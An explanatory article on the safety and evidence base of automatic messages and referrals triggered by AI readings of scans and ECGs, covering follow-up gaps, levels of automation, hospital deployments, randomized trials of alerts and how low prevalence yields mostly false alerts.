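# Safety risks of automatic referrals and messages triggered by AI readings of scans and ECGs

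## What happens between an AI finding and a referral or message?

Hospitals increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity). An AI finding is the output of that software, such as "possible lung embolism" or "probable weak heart pump". For a finding to affect a patient's care, somebody has to see it, decide whether it matters and arrange a test or an appointment, and hospitals have begun to automate parts of that work. Software can message a clinician, draft or place a referral to a specialist, write to the patient, and check later whether the visit took place. Most of this happens inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's system of patient records, orders and clinician inboxes.

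In emergencies, triage and notification software flags a suspected stroke or lung embolism and alerts a clinician, while a radiologist still reads the scan as usual. At the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), a health system based in Galveston, such software messages the whole care team and attaches a screenshot with a crosshair over the lesion, according to VentureBeat's *Breaking the intellectual bottleneck*. Other systems flag slower problems, such as calcium in the heart's arteries, small nodules in the lung or a heart that pumps weakly. A few minutes rarely matter in these cases, and the usual failure is that nobody acts on the finding for months.

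### Follow-up that nobody completes

Radiologists often notice something that needs another look later, and they write a recommendation into the report. In *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, White, Aronson and colleagues (2022) examined 4,911 imaging studies from a large primary care practice in Boston, found recommendations in 532 of the reports, and traced 593 separate recommendations through the patients' records. For 87.4%, somebody had done what the radiologist advised or the record gave an acceptable reason why not. The other 75 stayed open, and 31 of those posed a clinically significant risk, typically because a lesion looked like a new cancer and the record showed no follow-up.

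That is a good result for this field. White and colleagues cite earlier studies in which between 29% and 77% of recommendations for more imaging led to the imaging. *Assessment of the Response to Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography Report Recommendations* found that 53% of recommendations at one centre were not carried out. *Clinical Relevance and Follow-Up of Incidental CT Imaging Findings for COVID-19 Diagnosis* covers 94 patients with unexpected findings on CT, and clinicians did not pursue the recommendation for 45 of them. In *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT*, 18 of 34 reports that plainly recommended dedicated breast imaging led to it. The trade press tends to quote a lower number. In MedCity News' *The Last Mile Problem in AI Radiology*, Angela Adams writes that completion can be as low as about 30% in some settings. She gives no source, and she created Inflo Health, which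 sells follow-up software. Her figure is near the bottom of the range that White and colleagues cite, so it is better read as a bad case than as a typical one.

Some of the spread comes from how researchers count completion. White's team read the free-text notes and treated a recommendation as settled if the referring doctor had documented a disagreement with it, or if the patient had refused or died. When they used only coded data (test results and clinic visits), the completion rate was 69.1%. Automated software that read only the coded fields would have treated 183 recommendations as neglected, although 108 of them (59%) needed no further action.

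In 43 of the 75 cases with a real gap in follow-up, the record showed an agreed plan, but nobody had placed the order or booked the appointment. Another 26 had no agreed plan, and in only six had the patient cancelled or not turned up. Follow-up was more common when the radiologist had contacted the referring doctor directly (93.6% against 84.8%), but radiologists presumably do this for the more alarming findings, so the contact itself may explain only part of the difference.

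AI that finds more abnormalities adds to this pile. Nishith Khandwala, who runs the hospital AI company Bunkerhill Health, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered cardiac risk screening* that a very large health system might scan 100,000 people and receive a list of 9,000 at risk, with no staff to work through it. He has a commercial interest, but the problem is real and is the main argument for automating the steps after detection.

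### Six steps, two patients

The chain from finding to care has six steps: detect, apply a threshold, match to the patient and responsible clinician, compose, send or order, and confirm completion. Two invented patients illustrate these steps. Ruth, 63, has a chest CT in an emergency department after a fall. She has no broken ribs, but her coronary arteries contain calcium, a sign of plaque. Samuel, 58, has a routine ECG before a hernia operation. Clinic staff see nothing unusual in the tracing, but the hospital also runs an AI-ECG, a model that uses the tracing to estimate a disease or risk that a clinician would often not see there. Its output suggests that Samuel's heart is pumping weakly.

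Ruth's scanner sends her images to the hospital's image archive, where radiologists read them, and the archive forwards a copy to the AI software. At UTMB, a neural network trained on images then calculates an Agatston score, a standard measure of how much calcium the arteries hold. Samuel's ECG machine sends its recording to the hospital's ECG database, and the model there returns a probability. At this point, only the specialists who read scans and tracings and the staff who run the AI might see either result. A radiologist can check Ruth's finding by looking for the calcium on her scan, but checking Samuel's requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the beating heart, because nobody can confirm the finding from the ECG itself.

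A score or a probability is not yet an alert. The hospital sets a cut-off, and only results above it travel further. UTMB messages patients who score 100 or more and have no known heart care, and adds a phone call from 300. Ruth scores 340. Samuel's probability is also above the line his hospital has drawn. Where the line sits determines which mistakes the chain will make:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags.
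- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct.

Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity, so the hospital misses fewer patients but sends more false alerts (alerts for a condition the patient does not have). A doctor who opens a message mostly wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. PPV depends on the patients as well as the software. When a condition is rare, most alerts are for people who do not have it, even if the model is good. Results below the cut-off are generally not sent to anyone.

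Next the software has to match the result to a patient and to a clinician who will take responsibility for it. An identifier stored with the scan or tracing normally links it to the patient. Finding the right clinician is harder, because the doctor who orders a test is often not the one who looks after the patient. The emergency doctor who ordered Ruth's CT may never see her again, and Samuel's surgeon is focused on a hernia. In the PICTURE trial, a study of calcium notification with 202 participants, the message goes to the patient's cardiologist if there is one (heart-rhythm specialists do not count) and otherwise to the primary care doctor, according to BiotechHunter's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*. Such rules need an up-to-date record. White and colleagues found nine open cases with a failed handover, where the primary care doctor had left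 the practice or a different doctor had ordered the scan.

At this stage, the software also checks whether the finding is new by pulling diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits from the EHR. At UTMB, it takes some of this information from coded fields and uses GPT-4o, a language model, to work out other details from the visit notes, such as whether the patient already takes a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug). The clinicians who will receive the message typically don't see any of this data exchange.

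Composing the message can be as simple as filling in a template. In the PICTURE trial, the clinician's message states that calcium is present and includes images and the guideline recommendation to consider a statin. For Samuel, the software might prepare an order for an echocardiogram, with a line giving the reason. If the hospital requires a signature, the draft stays in the EHR, where the clinician responsible for signing it can open it.

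A message arrives in an inbox, where the reader can ignore it, but an order enters another department's work queue, where staff seek the insurer's approval, book a slot and call the patient. From then on, people who never saw the AI finding are acting on it. Ruth's doctor gets a message, and if her hospital follows the PICTURE design, Ruth gets one at the same moment through the patient portal, so she may well read about the finding before her doctor does. Samuel's order appears in the echocardiography lab's queue, and he learns about it when someone calls to schedule the test.

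The last step is closing the loop, which means confirming that the recommended care took place or that someone knowingly declined it. A read receipt does not count as confirmation. Adams lists the acceptable endings as a completed exam, a completed referral, or a clinical decision with a documented reason. For this step, data from the appointment system, the prescription list and the echocardiogram report goes back to whoever tracks the case. Samuel's loop closes when the ultrasound result arrives and his doctor has dealt with it, even if his heart is normal. Ruth's closes when she sees a cardiologist or starts treatment, or when her doctor records why neither is needed. Software needs a due date to detect overdue care, but 61.9% of the recommendations that White and colleagues studied had no time frame.

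### Three kinds of trigger

Ruth's and Samuel's chains both start with AI that reads the image or signal itself. This AI can pick up things nobody wrote down. Coronary calcium is the standard example. The physician Ron Blankstein told Hall (2026) that radiologists have traditionally often ignored it or buried it in the body of the report. But the software may also misread the image or signal, and there may be no written human finding to compare its reading with.

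Other software extracts findings from the clinician's written report. When a radiologist has described a nodule, for example, the program finds that sentence and puts the patient on a list. It cannot recover anything the radiologist left out, and its errors come from misreading the text. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, a survey of medical language models by Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), notes that tools of this general type often miss negations and misread abbreviations. A program that misses a negation can record a nodule when the radiologist wrote "no nodule".

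Hospitals also combine image-based calcium scoring with report mining. Aidoc's *From Pixels to Prevention*, a vendor's account of one such system, describes a human navigator who handles the cardiology referrals.

An agent is a language model that reads records, chooses steps and acts through software tools, for example by drafting a referral. Bunkerhill sells a platform called Carebricks on which hospitals build agents. According to HIT Consultant (2026), when Bunkerhill's algorithms detect dangerous calcium levels, these agents can automatically initiate cardiology referrals, coordinate follow-up and message providers. An agent may combine an image score with notes, prescriptions and appointment data, so an error in any of them can cause it to make a mistake. It can also choose the wrong next step when every input is correct.

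Researchers have studied the start of this chain much more than its end. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published work across nine stages of radiology and found it concentrated on image analysis and reporting, with fewer studies of follow-up and patient engagement.

### How much the software does alone

Chains with the same trigger can differ widely in which steps happen without a person. The four levels here cover most of that range, with Ruth's cardiology referral as the example.

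| Level | What the software does | If no clinician responds |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Tells her doctor about the calcium | No referral |
| Draft for signature | Prepares the referral and holds it until a clinician signs | No referral |
| Act unless cancelled | Announces the referral and places it after a set delay | The referral goes out |
| Act alone | Places the referral at once and logs it | The referral has already gone |

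The important difference in the table is between the second level, drafting for signature, and the third, acting unless cancelled. Drafting for signature includes an approval step, meaning that a named person must accept an action before the software carries it out. Acting unless cancelled has no such step, even though a clinician could in principle intervene. At the first two levels, nothing happens if the doctor is busy or absent, which is the old problem of missed follow-up. From the third level on, the action goes ahead if the doctor doesn't respond, and a wrong referral reaches the patient unless somebody catches it.

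Ye and colleagues classify medical language models on their own scale, which runs from general information to agents under human supervision. At the top level, for example, an agent assembles prior results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off. This corresponds to the second row of the table, and their scale does not include the two rows below it.

It makes more sense to rate each action than a whole product. A system may send messages without approval but leave every referral to a doctor, so it would be misleading to call it autonomous or supervised without specifying the action.

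### Three deployments

Stamford Health, a health system in Connecticut, is near the cautious end. In October 2024, it announced a coronary calcium tool from Bunkerhill (Stamford Health, 2024), and it has since added one that measures calcium on the aortic valve, an early sign that the valve may be narrowing. Both run in the background on chest CTs that doctors order for other reasons. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Heart Disease Faster* (Hodson, 2026) reports that when a score is high, the tools automatically notify the ordering physician and recommend a cardiology referral. The physician decides whether to refer the patient, so Stamford is at the "inform" level for referrals, although the notification is automatic. This arrangement depends heavily on the ordering physician, who may be an emergency doctor, as in Ruth's case.

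Stamford's team tried the valve tool on roughly 300 patients. About a third had never had an echocardiogram for valve disease despite the calcium, and 11 had severe calcification with narrowing confirmed on echocardiogram. The team presented these numbers at an internal meeting and calls them early data. The results suggest that the tool finds real disease, but they provide little information about how often its recommendations lead to completed visits.

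Griffin Health, also in Connecticut, uses Inflo Health's software to search written imaging reports for lung nodules that need follow-up and produce a daily worklist, according to TechTarget's *Griffin Health combines AI & navigation in lung nodule follow-up program*. Its hospital produces more than 100,000 imaging studies a year and previously had no practical way to search them for these nodules. A navigator, who is a certified radiologic technologist, opens each patient's record and checks whether the follow-up has already happened, including at other hospitals through the state's health information exchange. If it has not, she contacts the patient's primary care doctor's office, or the patient directly if they don't have one.

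This is also "inform", but stricter than Stamford's version, because the software sends its output only to the navigator, who decides whether anyone else hears about it. White and colleagues found that most of the apparent gaps in the coded data were not real. Her record check addresses that problem, but it takes staff time. Griffin also started the program without involving its primary care physicians and had to explain it to them afterwards. Christine Cooper, the vice president in charge, now advises others against doing this.

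UTMB has automated much more. Bunkerhill Health announced in January 2026 that more than 15 of its agents were live there, and by July there were 22, according to *Bunkerhill Health raises $55 million to put AI agents to work* (Garfinkle, 2026). They work on heart risk, aortic aneurysms and lung nodules, and on administrative jobs such as sorting referral queues and requesting insurers' approval. UTMB's vice president for innovation says staff can put an idea into use within days. That is quick for software used in patient care, and it leaves little time to study an agent before it goes live unless the hospital sets time aside.

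The calcium chain has the best public description. According to VentureBeat, the software analyses about 450 scans a month and identifies five to ten high-risk patients. After a person confirms the calcium score and risk tier, messages go automatically to the patient and the primary care doctor. People still phone the patients with the highest scores, though UTMB is piloting tools to automate those calls too. "Draft for signature" is the closest level, but it fits imperfectly because the reviewer approves the finding and its category, and the message follows from that. A message could therefore go to the wrong person or contain an error even if the reviewer was right about the finding and category.

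The other agents are harder to classify because too little is public to determine how automated most of the 22 are. In its July 2026 funding announcement, Bunkerhill Health describes one that ranks kidney patients by severity, escalates the urgent ones and routes others to telemedicine, and another that carries lung nodules "through to the right follow-up". The company does not specify there which of these actions a clinician approves first. Read literally, its wording suggests that the software acts alone, but McCaffrey, UTMB's chief AI officer, told Fierce Healthcare that the screening programs still rely on physicians for adjudication and management.

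According to the same announcement, the agents cut average specialist waits by more than 50%, addressed urgent nodule cases 80% faster and doubled the share of follow-up that matches guidelines. *Bunkerhill raises $55M for hospital-built clinical AI agents* (Dina, 2026) notes that these are the company's own unaudited figures from a single institution. Bunkerhill published no patient counts or comparison periods with them. The figures measure speed and process, not how many patients received a wrong message or an unnecessary test.

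UTMB Health's *New AI-driven early detection tool leads to diagnosis of cardiac disease* (2026) describes a man whose stamina had gradually declined and whose routine CT showed coronary calcium. Clinicians then uncovered cardiac symptoms, and he had a dedicated heart CT, a stress test and an invasive angiogram before surgeons restored the blood flow to his heart. The AI finding started the process, and each later test could have shown his doctors if the finding was wrong. A patient with a false alert could go through some of the same tests before anyone discovered the error.

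## Do automatic notifications improve patients' care?

Bunkerhill's figures from UTMB cannot show what would have happened without the software. Randomized trials can, and the most convincing ones concern heart valves. In two US trials, researchers sent automatic messages to only some clinicians, and more patients in the message groups later had a valve procedure. Results are more mixed for messages triggered by an AI diagnosis, and there is very little evidence on referrals sent without anyone's approval.

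Valve disease suits automatic notifications because many patients go untreated even though the diagnosis is in their record and an effective treatment exists. In aortic stenosis, the valve through which blood leaves the heart becomes stiff and narrow. In mitral regurgitation, a different valve leaks backwards. An echocardiogram shows both conditions, and surgeons or cardiologists can treat both, often through a catheter instead of open surgery. *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications for the Identification and Treatment* (Batchelor, Lindman and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of patients with severe aortic stenosis and symptoms never get a new valve, and that average life expectancy without treatment is about two years once symptoms begin.

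### ALERT

*Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* (Batchelor, Lindman and Coylewright, 2026) describes the larger trial, ALERT. Between August 2024 and September 2025, the researchers enrolled 765 clinicians at 35 hospitals in five US health systems and randomized them to receive inbox messages about significant valve disease or to work as usual. They randomized clinicians rather than patients because a message about one patient may change how a doctor treats the next.

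The notifications relied on clinicians' written echocardiogram reports, not on an AI reading of the images. Software called Tempus Next extracted the measurements from the text. For aortic stenosis, it usually required a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less (or an equivalent flow ratio) together with raised pressure or flow speed across the valve. If the measurements contradicted each other, the research team and the hospital's lead investigator reviewed the case before any message went out. For mitral regurgitation, the software searched for the words "severe" or "moderate-to-severe". It skipped patients who already had a valve procedure or specialist visit scheduled, because unnecessary messages can make clinicians less responsive to later ones.

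Each message named the patient, summarized the findings and gave the guideline recommendations. It arrived one to five days after an outpatient's echocardiogram or an inpatient's discharge. For outpatients, it went to whoever had ordered the test. For inpatients, the software looked first for a cardiologist who had ordered the test, then for a cardiologist managing the patient, then for the primary care doctor, and finally for any other clinician who had ordered it. In their design paper, Batchelor and colleagues concede that the primary care doctor listed in the record is not always correct, and suggest that future systems might try the ordering clinician first. That would fix this problem, but in a case like Ruth's it would send the message to the emergency doctor.

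The main outcome combined two events within 90 days: a valve procedure, and a clinic visit with the heart team, the group of specialists who decide on valve treatment. A procedure counts for more than a visit, so the researchers analysed the two with a win ratio. This method compares every patient in the alert group with patients in the control group, one pair at a time:

1. If one patient had a valve procedure before the other, that patient wins the pair.
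2. If neither had a procedure, the one who saw the heart team first wins.
3. If neither event separates them, the pair is a tie and does not count.

In ALERT, the alert group won 127 pairs for every 100 that the control group won, which gives a win ratio of 1.27. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.05 to 1.54, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

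The win ratio of 1.27 leaves out ties, which, judging by the event rates, must have made up around half of the pairs or more, so it does not mean that 27% more patients benefited. Cardiac Interventions Today's *ALERT Study of Integrated EHR Platform Addresses Health Disparities* (2026), drawing on a press release from the device maker Medtronic, also misread the ratio, reporting that the messages were 27% more effective than usual care at notifying clinicians. That cannot be right, because clinicians in the control group received no messages.

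The plain percentages are more useful. In the notification group, 13.4% of patients had a valve procedure and 22.7% saw the heart team, compared with 9.6% and 17.9% in the control group. That is about one extra procedure for every 26 patients flagged and one extra visit for every 21, which is a good result for a message that costs almost nothing to send. The true benefit may be larger, because the control group's rates were nearly double the roughly 5% and 10% that the researchers had expected. Most hospitals had told their clinicians about the study beforehand, which may have made them more attentive to valve disease in all patients.

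The gain was clearer for aortic stenosis than for mitral regurgitation (a leaking mitral valve). For mitral patients, the messages led to more heart-team visits but no clear rise in procedures within 90 days, according to a summary of *Automated Alerts to Improve Timely Evaluation and Treatment of Valvular Heart Disease* on the American College of Cardiology's education site. These patients often need more tests before doctors can decide on treatment, so 90 days may have been too short.

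Deaths, however, were more common in the alert group. American College of Cardiology's *ALERT* (2026), a report from the conference where Batchelor presented the trial, gives 43 deaths in the alert group and 18 in the control group. The alert group was larger, with 1,137 echocardiograms against 879, but its death rate was still higher, at about 3.8% against 2.0%. One physician who rated the paper for a McMaster University service called mortality "slightly higher" with alerts, which seems too mild for a rate nearly twice as high. A crude calculation that ignores the grouping of patients under clinicians suggests that chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 40 trials.

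It is still hard to see how the messages could have caused the extra deaths. At the control group's rate, the alert group would have had about 23 deaths, but it had roughly 20 more. The messages led to roughly 40 extra valve procedures. Half of those would have had to be fatal to explain the difference, and valve procedures are far less dangerous than that. It is more likely that the groups differed from the start, which can easily happen when researchers randomize clinicians and some of them look after sicker patients. Either way, ALERT provides no evidence that alerts save lives. The win ratio did not include death, so a patient who had a valve procedure and died a week later could still count as a win.

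Tempus AI, which sells the software, sponsored the trial and funded it with Medtronic, which sells replacement valves. Employees of both companies co-wrote the design paper, and Medtronic helped review the protocol and validate the analysis. Both companies profit if hospitals buy alerts that lead to more valve procedures. Randomization protects the comparison from much of this influence, but not the choice of outcome. The trial measured procedures and visits over 90 days, not how patients felt or how long they lived.

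### DETECT AS

An earlier trial, DETECT AS, followed patients for longer. Tanguturi, Abou-Karam and Cheng's *Electronic Provider Notification to Facilitate the Recognition and Management* (2025) reports that the trial randomized 285 clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, who together had 939 patients with signs of severe aortic stenosis. When a completed echocardiogram showed a valve area of 1.0 cm² or less, clinicians in the message group received an email and a message in the EHR with guideline advice for that patient. The messages arrived within a week of the test, according to UCSF's *Electronic Alerts Improve Treatment Rates of Valvular Heart Disease* (2025).

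After one year, 48.2% of patients in the message group had a new aortic valve, against 37.2% under usual care. That is one extra valve replacement for every nine patients, a much bigger effect than in ALERT, although the two figures are not directly comparable because DETECT AS covered only aortic stenosis and gave clinicians a year to act. Among patients with symptoms, who have the strongest case for a new valve, the rates were 60.7% in the message group and 46.5% under usual care.

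The effect on survival is less certain. Over the year, patients in the message group lived an average of 12 days longer, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Crawford notes in *Benefits of Nudging in Severe Aortic Stenosis* that the difference in deaths, 12% against 14%, was not significant, and that hospital admissions for heart failure did not differ. Together, these results suggest a small survival benefit that a trial of this size could not establish.

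The messages seemed to help most where undertreatment was worst. The effect was larger in women, in people over 80 and in patients who had their echocardiogram while in hospital. Elmariah, Abou-Karam and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Provider Notification Mitigates Age Disparities in the Treatment*, later split the results by age:

| Age | Valve replacement with messages | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
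| Under 65 | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| 65 to 80 | 53.9% | 42.6% |
| Over 80 | 40.7% | 26.0% |

SCAI's *Electronic Provider Notifications Increase Lifesaving Valve Replacement by More Than 50%* (2026), a press release from a society of heart-catheter specialists, headlines the large gain for people over 80. But only about 110 patients were under 65, too few to show that messages don't work in younger people, and the conference abstract reports no formal test of whether the effect differs by age. ALERT, which had twice as many patients, included such tests and found no clear difference by age or sex. It is safer to conclude that messages help patients in general than that they correct a bias against older people or women.

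The DETECT AS researchers also have links to industry. Mass General Brigham's *notifications improve treatment for valvular heart disease* discloses that Tanguturi is co-principal investigator on a grant from Edwards Lifesciences, another maker of replacement valves, and that Elmariah has received grants and consulting fees from the company.

### How much a message leaves undone

Most flagged patients in ALERT neither had a procedure nor saw the heart team within 90 days, even when their clinician received a message. Some did not need either so soon. But reminders that are easier to overlook leave many patients unreferred, even among those with severe disease. *Beyond Referral* (Spetko and Strom, 2026) discusses a Canadian centre that added an automatic prompt to its echocardiogram reports for doctors to refer patients with moderate or severe aortic stenosis. Over a median of 226 days, doctors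 referred 61% of the severe cases and 22% of the moderate ones.

The death rate was 19.6% among patients who were not referred and 2.3% among those who were. Much of that gap probably reflects doctors choosing not to refer people who were already very ill, and the study had no control group. But nearly half of the unreferred patients who died had no compelling reason for the lack of a referral, and almost a third of all unreferred patients did not know they had aortic stenosis. A prompt in a report reaches only the doctor who reads it, so also sending a message to the patient might have helped.

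A University of Pennsylvania team had more success with a less demanding reminder, a note in the echocardiogram report recommending a repeat scan. The share of patients who had one after six to twelve months rose from 30.8% to 38.2%, according to AuntMinnie's *ASE*, a conference report. Deaths did not differ. University of Ottawa Heart Institute's *Impact of Automatic Prompts in Echocardiographic Reports on Referral to Cardiology*, a trial registration, describes a randomized comparison of two versions of a report prompt with no prompt. The registry lists the study as active but no longer recruiting.

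### Testing a message is different from testing a diagnosis

The ALERT and DETECT AS trials show that a message about a known abnormality can get more patients treated. Both trials started from echocardiograms that clinicians had already read, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI that finds the abnormality itself would also get more patients treated. Vendors and hospitals may nonetheless be tempted to cite them as proof that medical AI improves care.

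Errors in ALERT came mainly from the original measurements or from extracting the text. The design paper reports that in an earlier study at two US hospital systems, 92.9% of the patients whom the software identified as having moderate or severe aortic stenosis did have it. An AI-ECG relies on much weaker evidence. Suppose that 100 messages about confirmed disease lead to five extra treatments, roughly the increase ALERT found in heart-team visits. If an AI diagnosis is correct 40% of the time, only 40 of 100 messages concern people with the disease, and the gain falls to two extra treatments. The other 60 people need a test to show that they don't have it, and doctors who keep seeing normal results may respond less often. The AI finding also has to lead to an echocardiogram before anyone can discuss treatment.

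This arithmetic leaves out a big advantage of AI diagnosis: an AI-ECG can find people whom nobody suspects, whereas ALERT could only help patients who had already had an echocardiogram. It is unknown how much this helps patients with valve disease. *Delay and attrition in severe aortic stenosis*, a systematic review of 19 studies covering about 52,000 patients, found no study with data specific to severe aortic stenosis from before the echocardiogram, the stage at which an AI-ECG would help. At the echocardiogram stage, an AI-assisted alert system raised detection of severe stenosis from 2.4% to 4.1%, but higher detection does not by itself mean better care.

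Ruth's situation is somewhere in between, since the AI finds the calcium but a doctor can check it on the scan. The NOTIFY-1 trial (Sandhu et al., 2023) tested a similar process. An algorithm looked for coronary calcium on old chest CTs, and the researchers then randomized 173 patients who were not taking a statin. When the patient and the primary care doctor received a message with an image of the calcium, 51.2% of patients had a statin prescription within six months, compared with 6.9% without a message. The effect is large, but the trial was small, and a statin prescription does not necessarily prevent a heart attack.

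### Trials of AI-ECG alerts

Samuel's case resembles what the Mayo Clinic tested in the EAGLE trial. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiograms for Identification of Patients with Low Ejection Fraction*, randomized 120 primary care teams caring for 22,641 adults with no known heart failure. An AI model read each patient's routine ECG for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Only the intervention teams saw the results, and positive results came with advice to consider an echocardiogram.

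Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients in the intervention group and 1.6% in the control group, about one extra diagnosis for every 200 ECGs. Among patients with a positive AI result, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. The 19.5% figure understates how often the AI was right, because only 49.6% of intervention patients with a positive result had an echocardiogram to confirm it. Among those who did, roughly two in five had a weak heart.

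The trial therefore tested the diagnosis and the message together. Half of the flagged patients did not have the confirming test within 90 days, and most of those who did turned out not to have the condition. However, there was no large increase in unnecessary scans. Echocardiogram use barely rose across all patients, and in the control group, where nobody saw the AI result, doctors still ordered one for 38.1% of similar patients. EAGLE is good evidence that an AI-ECG can lead to earlier diagnoses, but it did not show that those patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

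In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), researchers in Taiwan report an effect on deaths in a study of 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. The AI estimated each patient's risk of dying from the ECG, and physicians in the intervention group received a report and a warning message about patients at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% in the control group had died. That would be one death avoided for about every 140 patients, a large benefit for a cheap test that most of them were having anyway.

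This result calls for caution. The confidence interval for the reduction runs from 30% down to 1%, so the true effect could be close to nothing. It is also unclear how the alert could have prevented the deaths, since a warning that a patient may die does not identify the problem or what to do about it, and the paper does not establish a mechanism. More intensive care is a plausible explanation, because patients with high-risk ECGs received more of it and most of the benefit was in that group. But cardiac deaths in that group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a larger effect than almost any treatment achieves, and with so few deaths, chance can greatly exaggerate an effect. No second randomized trial of this alert appears to have been published, and a hospital should want one before relying on the mortality figure.

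ARISE, also from Taiwan and from 2024, tested alerts for a type of heart attack in which a blocked coronary artery must be reopened urgently. Lin, Liu and colleagues included 43,234 patients at one hospital. When the AI detected this type of heart attack on an ECG, it alerted the cardiologists on duty. The median time from arrival in the emergency department to reopening the artery was 82 minutes with alerts and 96 minutes without. A cardiologist could confirm the finding on the same ECG, and the patient was about to have the arteries examined anyway, so a wrong alert would usually be discovered quickly. Samuel's doctors have no such check, so the success of ARISE does not show that alerts would work for silent conditions like his.

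### Following up radiology reports

The missed recommendations that White and colleagues studied need a different kind of message, one triggered by the text of the radiologist's report. *Preventing Delayed and Missed Care by Applying Artificial Intelligence to Trigger Radiology Imaging Follow-up* (Domingo, Galal and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that Northwestern Medicine, a health system in Chicago, has run since late 2020. Language software reads imaging reports for follow-up recommendations about the lungs and the adrenal glands (two small glands above the kidneys) and alerts the responsible clinician in the EHR. The patient also gets a letter later about the follow-up.

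In about 13 months, the system read more than 570,000 reports and flagged about 29,000, which led to nearly 5,000 interactions with physicians and more than 2,400 completed follow-ups. No hospital could pay people to read that many reports for this purpose. But without a randomized control group, we can't tell how many of those follow-ups would have happened anyway. Some would have, since most recommendations in White and colleagues' practice were completed without any such software.

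The letter to the patient may be the most useful part of the design. An alert to a clinician fails if the clinician has left the practice, is on holiday or does not open it, and the patient never learns that anything was missed. A letter lets the patient seek follow-up directly. It can also worry someone whose doctor has already followed up the finding, so the system needs to check for completed follow-up at other hospitals before sending one.

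### Referrals without approval

All of these systems sent information and left the decision to a person. Some hospitals in ALERT added a one-click button for heart-team referrals, but a clinician still had to press it. When Batchelor and colleagues designed the trial, they considered automatic referral to a valve clinic, which they thought might further reduce bias by individual doctors. They chose messages because hospitals could adopt them more easily and because they leave room for clinical judgment, and left direct referral to future studies. The DETECT AS team likewise plans to explore what SCAI calls "more proactive strategies". No published randomized trial appears to have tested software that places referrals based on an AI reading of a scan or ECG without a clinician's approval.

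The closest evidence comes from palliative care. *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at 11 US hospitals with about 24,000 older inpatients who had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The EHR automatically ordered a palliative care consultation, which went ahead unless the clinician cancelled it ("act unless cancelled" in the earlier table). The share of patients who received a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, a far larger increase than any message in ALERT or DETECT AS produced.

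This trial strongly supports the idea that making an action the default gets it done more often. It gives weaker support to automatic referrals from AI findings, because these patients had established diagnoses and the order led to a bedside conversation, whereas a mistaken cardiology referral can lead to further tests, some of them invasive. Consultations more than doubled, but the length of hospital stays, the trial's main outcome, did not change.

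## How often is the AI finding wrong, and what does a wrong one set off?

Mistaken referrals can be rare or weekly, depending on how often the AI findings that trigger them are wrong. The accuracy figures that vendors and researchers usually quote are a poor guide to this. At a cancer hospital near Paris, software classified almost 98% of patients correctly, but two of every three alerts were wrong.

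### Why an accurate model can send mostly false alerts

People with cancer are prone to blood clots, and radiologists sometimes find a clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism) on a scan ordered only to check the tumour. Ammari, Orfali Camez and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested software that looks for such clots on the routine CT scans of 3,047 patients at the Gustave Roussy cancer centre. Two radiologists reviewed the scans it flagged.

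The software flagged 36 of the 37 patients with a known clot, a sensitivity of 97.3%. Of the 3,010 patients without one, it correctly left 2,942 alone, a specificity of 97.7%. But it sent 104 alerts in total and 68 of them were false, which gives a PPV of 34.6%. (One sentence in the paper calls the 68 "false negatives", but the other figures show that this is a slip.)

False alerts outnumbered true ones because patients without a clot outnumbered patients with one by about 80 to 1. An error rate of 2.3% among 3,010 people produces 68 false alerts, whereas even perfect detection among 37 people could produce only 37 true ones. The general formula is:

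PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of scanned patients who have the condition, here 37 out of 3,047, or 1.21%. The top of the fraction is the share of all patients who get a true alert, and the bottom adds those who get a false one. For Gustave Roussy:

1. True alerts: 0.973 × 0.0121 = 0.0118
2. False alerts: 0.0226 × 0.9879 = 0.0223
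3. PPV: 0.0118 ÷ (0.0118 + 0.0223) = 0.346

Prevalence varies a lot, even among cancer patients. *Incidental pulmonary embolism in patients with cancer* (Wiklund, Medson and Elf, 2022) found clots on 75 of 1,892 scans, about 4%. Prevalence would be higher still among patients scanned because their doctors suspected a clot. The table shows how PPV changes with prevalence and specificity when sensitivity is held at 97.3%.

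| Patients with a clot | PPV if specificity is 97.7% | PPV if specificity is 99.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 35% | 86% |
| 4% | 64% | 95% |
| 15% | 88% | 99% |

These calculations assume that the software performs equally well in each group, but patients with symptoms may have larger clots that are easier to detect.

The right-hand column is realistic. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) tested a different product, from Aidoc, on 5,042 patients at a large London hospital trust. Only 1.6% had a known clot, yet 81 of the 93 alerts were correct, a PPV of 87.1%. The specificity was 99.8%, which means about 2 false alerts for every 1,000 patients without a clot, compared with 23 at a specificity of 97.7%. Hospitals choosing between products for a rare condition should therefore compare specificity to the first decimal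 place.

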